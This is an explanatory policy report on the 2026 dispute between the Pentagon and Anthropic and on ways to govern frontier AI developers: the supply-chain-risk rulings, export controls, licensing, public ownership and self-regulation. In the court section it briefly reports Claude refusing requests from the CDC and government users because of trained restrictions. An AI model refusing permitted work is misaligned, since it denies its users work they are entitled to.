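US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

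That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

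On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He never used the Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it authorizes such an order.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The government then took three kinds of action:

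- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out.
- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if that activity had nothing to do with defence.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic from Pentagon supply chains under two different statutes.

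Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the newer of the two statutes sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin heard the other case in San Francisco.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
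| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the government can protect | National security systems | Covered information technology more generally |
| Ruling | Judge Lin: unlawful, 27 August | D.C. Circuit: lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

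### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin ruled on the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commerce, and the Section 3252 designation. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. Lin held that the designation was unlawful because Section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term.

Technical evidence also helped Anthropic. The Pentagon first warned that the company might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users typed into it. The government then said its real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

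Lin found procedural failures too. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress what milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not do so.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process by acting without notice. The Pentagon had complained in its memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

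### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), however, held that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once, and that a recent dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

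Lin had described similar incidents quite differently. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

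The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Section 4713 lets an agency act first and give notice later if national security urgently requires it, and the judges found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. They rejected the speech claim because Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing government work, and the Pentagon acted only when contract negotiations broke down. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage on speech.

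Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. A supplier fits the description of "any person" who might "manipulate" a product more easily than that of an "adversary" who might "subvert" one. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives, which the difference in wording cannot explain.

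On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The email makes the security finding harder to believe, because an official who feared sabotage would hardly be trying to sign a deal with the suspected saboteur. But it also weakens the First Amendment claim, because it fits the D.C. Circuit's view that the Pentagon mainly wanted a contract term. Hegseth's ban on unrelated commerce is better evidence of punishment, since the Pentagon did not need the ban to stop using Claude.

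### What the rulings leave in force

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Lin's ruling covers the wider measures, including the ban on commerce. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and that the case was still open in November.

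The dispute also means that a commercial developer deciding whether it can afford to turn down defence work has to consider what its other customers might do. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March limited the damage, so nobody knows how accurate the estimate was.

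The effect on other suppliers depends on how broadly officials read the D.C. Circuit's ruling. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is reasonable because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government also conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. If trained refusals and an argument over contract terms are enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any developer that disagreed with it.

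### The June 2026 order and the export controls

While the lawsuits continued, the Trump administration turned to what developers could release. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, then design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was "covered". Developers of covered models would voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

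The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said developers could comply "without delaying new model releases", Quartz reported. This would be true if a developer gave access while still preparing its launch, but a developer with a finished model would have to wait or release it before the review ended.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Such a ban can affect Americans too, because a company that cannot quickly check every user's nationality may have to block everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

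The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about a fifth of a model's time as market leader if that lead lasts three months. Anthropic would have had little chance of a full court hearing in that time, and American export law exempts most such decisions from the usual rule-making procedures and much of the usual court review. A ruling in the supply-chain case took 200 days, even though the D.C. Circuit had agreed to speed up the case.

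Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Pentagon in February, on the day the government broke with Anthropic. The limits on GPT-5.6 therefore suggest that the administration was worried about powerful models in general, not only about a company it disliked. But without published reasons for the action against Fable, outsiders cannot tell how much the earlier quarrel with Anthropic contributed to it.

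A restricted release also affects competition, because the vetted organisations can use the new model before their competitors can. Officials are in effect choosing which companies get a head start, which a utility regulator would normally treat as discrimination between customers. Security may justify letting a bank's defenders test a model before criminals can use it, but it would not justify early access for a company that wanted the model to write advertisements.

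### Licensing in practice

By the end of June, many observers thought the United States had a licensing system for frontier models, meaning that companies needed permission before they could sell them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary order had in practice made approval compulsory, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. In October, the legal publication Lawfare reached a similar conclusion in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

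The order contains no such requirement, so this conclusion rests on how companies can expect officials to behave. A developer may refuse to share a model before release, but it has seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's model off the market and cannot know whether refusing would lead to the same treatment. That possibility makes the request voluntary only in a formal sense. However, the evidence comes from two companies in one month and does not show that officials would block every developer that declined.

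Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it. In November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Applicants for an ordinary licence can at least find out what to submit, how long a decision should take and how to appeal. Under this framework, a small developer approaching the frontier would struggle to find out whether the rules covered its model, while OpenAI and Anthropic could draw on their dealings with officials.

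The secrecy has bothered some people who wanted less regulation. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico, reports that AI executives who had funded Trump's deregulation campaign now want formal rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Fable arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing.

### The autumn accord

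President Trump's autumn 2026 accord with AI companies is legally the weakest of these measures. It is only morally binding, so it carries no fine and gives nobody a contract to enforce. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticises it for letting the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. President Biden had obtained similar voluntary commitments on testing and security from seven AI companies in July 2023.

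Such promises can gain some legal effect indirectly. If a company tells the public that it tests every model but doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. The government could also write the same promises into its purchasing contracts. But a company that defines its own oversight can avoid both constraints by promising very little.

An accord without legal force presumably does not restrain the president either, so a developer could keep every promise and still face an export-control order.

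### The case for speed, secrecy and control

The government has a serious argument for acting quickly. If a new model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, criminals could use it on the day of its release. An ordinary federal rule often takes more than a year to write, and by then several newer models would have replaced the one that prompted it. Export controls, by contrast, can take effect almost immediately.

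Some secrecy is also reasonable. If officials published their hacking test, developers could train models to score just below the limit, and foreign spies could learn which abilities worried the government most. Officials may also have intelligence about an attack and be unable to disclose it.

The case for control is strongest when the military already relies on a model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. For example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. A commander under attack could not wait for that call. The military would not let a missile maker approve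 each target, and elected officials have a better claim than company executives to decide how the country fights.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its terms or buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. It does not justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. Even before the final rulings, Lawfare argued that the government did not need extraordinary powers to drop a supplier. Buying elsewhere would be harder if all the leading developers kept the same restrictions, and Congress would then have a better reason to decide which military uses a supplier may refuse.

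### The criticism of "presidential regulation"

Legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman criticise this way of governing as "presidential regulation". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* makes the related complaint that the June order continued the administration's habit of relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary procedure. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of decisions about individual companies without clear rules.

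A utility commission has to hear both sides and give reasons that a court can review. If a president instead decides case by case, a company's treatment may depend on its relationship with the White House. Spending money on that relationship may then help the company more than spending it on safety, and large companies can better afford it. An administration friendly to a developer could also quietly let a dangerous model through.

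These powers differ considerably in their procedural safeguards, although critics sometimes treat all the measures as equally lawless. Section 4713 requires a written finding, notice and a chance to respond, and it allows a court challenge within 60 days, though officials can act first in an emergency. Those safeguards did not prevent Anthropic's exclusion, but they forced the government to defend its reasons in public. Export controls required much less public justification.

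A power with similar safeguards would still allow the speed and secrecy the government argues for. Officials could suspend a model at once for a few weeks, then justify the decision to a judge, in private if necessary. They could keep the test questions secret but publish which models the rules cover, how long a review may take and how to appeal. The 45-day suspension proposed in the FRONTIER Act is a step in that direction.

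## What would government ownership or a public competitor change?

Utility commissions and defence officials give orders to privately owned companies. A government could instead buy or take part of a company, or build its own AI system. Ownership normally combines a claim on profits with a say in decisions, but a government can have one without the other. Non-voting shares would give it a claim on profits but no vote, while a single share with special rights may let it stop a factory from closing even if that share never pays a dividend.

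### A small stake

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and could pay its returns to American households. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI would donate shares, and White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. On 5 June President Trump described a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies".

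A month later, news reports said OpenAI had offered a 5 per cent stake in the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the goal was for other AI developers to give up similar stakes. Tom's Hardware found no sign that any of them would. By early December nobody had announced a deal.

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, according to the Associated Press. At that value, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $87.5 billion, or about $257 for each of 340 million Americans. A fund that held this stake and paid out 5 per cent of its value every year would send each of them about $13 a year.

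A government's voting power would depend on the kind of share it held. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that one Anthropic share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. All the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9 per cent, however many there are. Another single share lets a trust elect most of the board.

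| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $87.5 billion | $875 billion |
| Value per American | $257 | $2,574 |
| Votes, if every share has one | 5% | 50% |
| Votes in Anthropic, with ordinary shares | About 2.5% | About 25% |
| Votes in Anthropic, with non-voting shares | None | None |

The government's ordinary shares would carry slightly more voting power than this, because Amazon, Google and some other holders have non-voting stock. But even a government with half of Anthropic's ordinary shares could not outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors. Anthropic has also put about 5 per cent of the company, in non-voting shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund resembles OpenAI's idea, except that the government has no part in it.

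The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is also mostly a claim on profits. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to Intel as grants. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. By June 2026 Intel's share price had risen fourfold, according to Competition Policy International's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).

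Government stakes in companies can be profitable without helping the people AI harms. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 federal investments in companies since January 2025, together worth $27 billion. The income goes back to the government with no defined use, and Schena sees no rule directing it to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

### A veto over particular decisions

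In June 2025 US Steel gave the government a "golden share" to win approval for its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share pays no dividend but lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company also needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or transfer production abroad. That September US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company dropped the plan after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use the veto.

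China's government holds "special management shares" in technology firms, usually through a state-backed fund that buys about 1 per cent of an important subsidiary. In 2021 one such fund bought 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained one of its three board seats. These shares mainly give officials influence over what the firms' platforms publish. A single director can be outvoted, so any veto has to come from the company's charter, which is seldom public, or from the state's power outside the boardroom.

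A golden share in an American AI developer could let the government block the company's sale to a foreign buyer, the transfer of a model's weights abroad, or the release of a model that failed a safety test. It would cost far less than a large stake and would not give the government a financial interest in the developer's profits. But unless its terms listed the decisions the government could block, it could become another way to license models without the safeguards of a licensing law.

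### A company designed by Congress

Congress can also create a private company and write its rules from the start, as it did in 1962 with Comsat to develop satellite communications. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964, half of them reserved for telephone and telegraph companies. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The Federal Communications Commission supervised its prices and had to ensure that communications companies got fair access to the satellites.

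Comsat produced results quickly. Its first satellite, Early Bird, began commercial service in 1965. But its ownership created a conflict of interest. AT&T bought 29 per cent of the shares, making it both the largest shareholder and the main customer, and it also owned undersea cables that competed with the satellites.

A chartered company could run a large computing cluster that many AI developers share. If Congress reserved half of its shares for the big cloud providers, as it reserved half of Comsat's for telephone companies, the providers would have the same conflict that AT&T had. Congress could avoid this by limiting each customer's stake. An AI company chartered now would have to catch up with established ones, whereas Comsat was building a new market.

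### Half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have decision-making power as well as money. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that Altman told Sanders he supported public ownership in principle but could not accept 50 per cent. Later that month Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the U.S. Treasury half of each large AI company.

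The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, large models or advanced robots. Each would pay a tax in new shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. A company with a billion shares would therefore issue another billion, and each existing share would lose half its value.

The company would also have to give the Treasury a matching share for every share it issued later, including those issued to employees. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half owned by the government, sold $10 billion of new shares. It would then be worth $110 billion, of which the government would own $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. The earlier private shareholders' stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion, which would give them a strong reason to want the company to borrow instead, or to build less.

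A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors to represent the public. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, and they could put those goals ahead of the company's profits. Because the bill covers every class of stock, Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second founders' share and a second trust share. If each pair split its votes equally, the commission would have half the votes on everything, instead of the 25 per cent in the table.

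If public directors held half of a board's votes, they could block a proposal but could not pass one that all the other directors opposed. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders says the public's representatives could refuse harmful decisions. But executives make many decisions without a board vote. If they could release a model without the board's approval, the public directors would need a rule requiring that approval before they could block a release, and they could not adopt the rule alone.

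The commission would also have trouble slowing the whole industry. The bill forbids it to use its votes in ways that coordinate how the companies compete. Release dates are part of that competition, so the ban, if enforced, might stop the commission from delaying dangerous models at several companies at once. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, and objects that government directors with the same goals on every board could coordinate competitors.

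Large companies would have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). This break-up differs from the one in Ramzanali's cloud bill because Sanders's bill defines an AI business as including both data centres and models, so a company could keep its AI cloud and models together.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That would cost about $350 billion a year. The bill says no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would presumably have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would be entitled to equal dividends, so an industry that is still borrowing to build would have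 to pay out about $700 billion a year in total.

In a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and BillTrack50 lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June.

### Public laboratories with private operators

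The government can own a laboratory and hire a contractor to run it, as the U.S. government does at its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The government owns the sites and equipment and decides what the laboratories work on. The contractor employs the scientists and manages the work for a fee. This lets the laboratories pay more than the civil service does, and the government can replace a contractor without moving the laboratory.

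In practice the choice of contractors can be narrow. A waste drum packed at Los Alamos burst underground in 2014 and contaminated a disposal site in New Mexico. The government later decided not to extend the contract of the consortium that ran Los Alamos. It chose a new consortium in 2018, but the University of California, which had helped run the laboratory since 1943, belonged to both.

An AI version would need a government data centre and a contractor experienced in training frontier models. The government would own the weights and could use them without negotiating terms. If the contractor were a commercial developer, it could use what it learned at public expense to improve its own products. Rules for federally funded research centres already require their operators to avoid conflicts of interest. For an AI laboratory, that might mean choosing a university or a new non-profit company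 as the contractor, though either would have to recruit from the commercial developers.

### Taking over a developer

Full nationalisation would give the state all of a developer's profits and control over its decisions. Supporters argue that elected officials should control a technology with great military power, and that one public project could guard its secrets better than several competing companies. The project could also delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a domestic rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of government project would be running the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028.

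The United States government took over the country's railways in December 1917, paid their owners rent based on earlier earnings, and returned the railways in March 1920. Temporarily taking over an AI developer would cost less than buying it, but would be harder to reverse than the railway takeover, because the developer's best researchers might have left and its models might be out of date.

There are several practical problems:

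- **Compensation.** At $1.75 trillion for Anthropic and $850 billion for OpenAI, the value that Competition Policy International reported in June, the two would cost $2.6 trillion. That is more than a third of annual federal spending.
- **Staff.** The government could own the chips and weights, but researchers could resign. Most federal employees earn less than $200,000 a year. Congress could exempt a public AI company from those limits, as it did for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that has paid its chief executive around $10 million a year.
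- **Foreign customers.** A bank in Paris might not want to send its documents to a company that the US government owned. Losing foreign revenue would leave taxpayers to cover more of the cost of new models.

Governments may therefore prefer partial controls. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argue that the US government will probably gain control over AI developers through lesser measures, adding more as its security concerns grow. Events have mostly fit this forecast. In June 2026 the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market, although it owned no shares in the company. But the thesis is hard to test, because a security review, an export control and a purchasing contract could all count as evidence for it. Each gives the state power over some decisions, while the owners keep the profits and make most other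 decisions.

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owns part of an AI company may lose money by regulating it. If delaying a model cut the value of a $1.75 trillion company by 10 per cent, a 5 per cent stake would lose $8.75 billion and a 50 per cent stake $87.5 billion. The conflict was obvious when OpenAI made its offer because, as Axios pointed out, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely.

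Companies might welcome this conflict. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying other developers would take a failed company's place. That policy would be harder to keep if voters received a cheque from the companies every year. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing firm, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

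The government already taxes these companies' profits at 21 per cent, which weakens the claim that any public share of the profits would corrupt regulation. But the tax applies to every profitable company, so it gives officials no reason to favour OpenAI over a competitor, whereas a stake in only one developer would give them a reason to favour that developer. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce that problem, though officials might still protect them from a startup in which the government owned nothing. Holding non-voting shares in an independent fund would keep officials out of company decisions, but voters could still want higher dividends.

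Another objection is that government ownership combines corporate and government power. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer treats full ownership and equity stakes as "hard" and "soft" forms of nationalisation. He argues that officials would decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers broad taxes or general regulations.

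Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. A public shareholder could, for example, publish its votes, as Sanders's commission would have to do every quarter. Officials can also pressure a company without owning any of it, as Anthropic found, but this shows only that avoiding public ownership will not keep politics out of AI. Thierer's objection is most persuasive against voting stakes that a president controls directly, and much weaker against a passive fund, which could share the profits while leaving regulation to someone else.

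### A public competitor

A public option would compete with private developers without taking them over. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that a government that relies on a few companies for AI exposes itself to those companies' commercial interests and foreign business ties. With its own computing power, models and experts, the government could meet its security needs directly and judge contractors' claims better. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports part of this argument, since a public laboratory would have had no separate terms of use to negotiate. But replacing a private supplier with a public laboratory would also remove a company that might refuse an abusive order.

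Most existing public programmes are much smaller than this. They mainly give researchers access to computing power, and few sell anything that would push down private prices. The table compares some of them with Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis, which had about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Private clusters have grown since then.

| Public programme | AI chips | Compared with Colossus in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
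| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 3% |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,800 | 5% |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 12% |
| IndiaAI Mission, India | About 38,000 | 19% |
| Solstice, United States (announced in 2025) | 100,000 | 50% |

The chips differ in power, so these percentages are rough. The programmes also differ in how public they are. India's government subsidises access to chips that private companies own. The US Energy Department announced Solstice as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle.

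The main American programme for academics is the National AI Research Resource. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, about 1.5 per cent of what businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the earlier data-centre example's price of $80,000 a chip, including buildings and power equipment, the full $2.6 billion would buy about 32,500 chips and leave nothing for staff or electricity. A smaller pilot began in 2024 and had helped about 400 research teams by mid-2025. The pilot depends partly on computing power and credits donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so it does little to make researchers independent of them. Under SB 53, California also began planning a public cluster called CalCompute.

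Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre used the Alps supercomputer to train Apertus, a public model they released in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code. Researchers can inspect it far more thoroughly than a commercial model. On release it was well behind the best commercial models, so it gave their customers little reason to switch.

A government might get a useful public option without training a frontier model, by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. No supplier could then withdraw the model or see what officials typed. The six-month lag of the best American open-weight model would not matter for much government work, though it might for defending networks against attackers with newer models. The government would save most of the training cost, but it would still depend on private developers to keep publishing their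 weights.

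## Who should regulate, and what does US law allow?

A commission like those that regulate electricity, a department under the president, or a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) could apply whatever rules Congress chooses for AI companies. An SRO is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency's supervision.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a self-regulatory organization instead.

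| | Utility-style commission | Executive department | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Permanent specialists on government pay | Access to intelligence and classified tests, also on government pay | Can hire from the industry at industry pay |
| Speed | Slow, because it holds hearings and gives reasons | Fast in an emergency, slow for ordinary rules | Drafts quickly, but an agency must approve its rules |
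| Independence | The president can probably dismiss federal commissioners, but not state ones | None from the president | Some from the president, less from its members |
| Funding | Usually charges on regulated companies | Mostly annual grants from Congress | Usually fees from members |
| Appeal | To a court | To a court, unless Congress has limited review | To the supervising agency, then a court |

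The best regulator depends on the task. A body run by developers might test models well, but it would be a poor judge of whether a developer had unfairly cut off a competitor. Electricity regulation already divides the work this way. A self-regulatory organization writes reliability standards for the American grid, while a federal commission approves them and regulates wholesale prices.

### How the brokers' regulator works

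Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. FINRA is a non-profit corporation that traces its history to 1939. Its power comes from federal securities law, which requires most of these firms to join. It inspects its members and can fine or expel those that break its rules or the securities laws.

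The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and hears appeals from members, who can then go to a federal court. In an August 2026 essay, the Cato Institute recalls that an early SEC chairman, William O. Douglas, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change self-regulators' rules and to enforce the law directly.

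Courts have since made that supervision legally required. A broker can hardly stay in business after FINRA expels it, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its procedure, and in April 2026 a district court rejected the firm's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*.

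### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July 2026. Leading developers would fund the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community (Fortune, 2026). The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If the tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026).

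Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. But a draft executive order soon stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told the president in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

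Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, an article for Lawfare, works out many of the details that these proposals left open:

- **Membership.** Every American developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The supervising agency would set the threshold, because existing members would gain from drawing it to suit themselves.
- **Board.** Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three. Member developers would elect the industry governors, while a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups.
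- **Rules.** The agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate.
- **Enforcement.** Staff would audit developers and test their models, including those that a developer uses only internally.
- **Money.** A charge on compute providers would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share.

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far above normal federal pay. A staff of 500 at that rate would cost $500 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of what businesses now spend annually on cloud infrastructure. The two-sided vote is a more serious obstacle than money, because it would let industry governors block any independent candidate they expected to be tough on them.

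Choosing a supervisor is also difficult. The administration's plan reportedly named the SEC, which has long experience with SROs but cannot judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Thomas would build a new agency within the Commerce Department around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) points out that the office cannot require developers to report incidents, so Congress would have to grant that power first.

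### What the critics say

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts a self-regulatory organization (SRO) only as a small part of public regulation and worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's help. It expects a similar organization for AI to be weaker still if no agency backs it.

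These objections apply most strongly to Hassabis's voluntary first stage. Thomas's version avoids some of them because it has a supervising agency, but it would still lack the body of law that FINRA enforces. Congress has never passed a general law on what frontier developers must do, so an AI regulator's first rules would largely come from its own members.

The Cato Institute argues that a loosely supervised private body exercises public power without answering to the public, but that close supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato proposes several smaller bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for hacking risks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more market-based system, in which developers could choose among competing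 government-authorised private certifiers and would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

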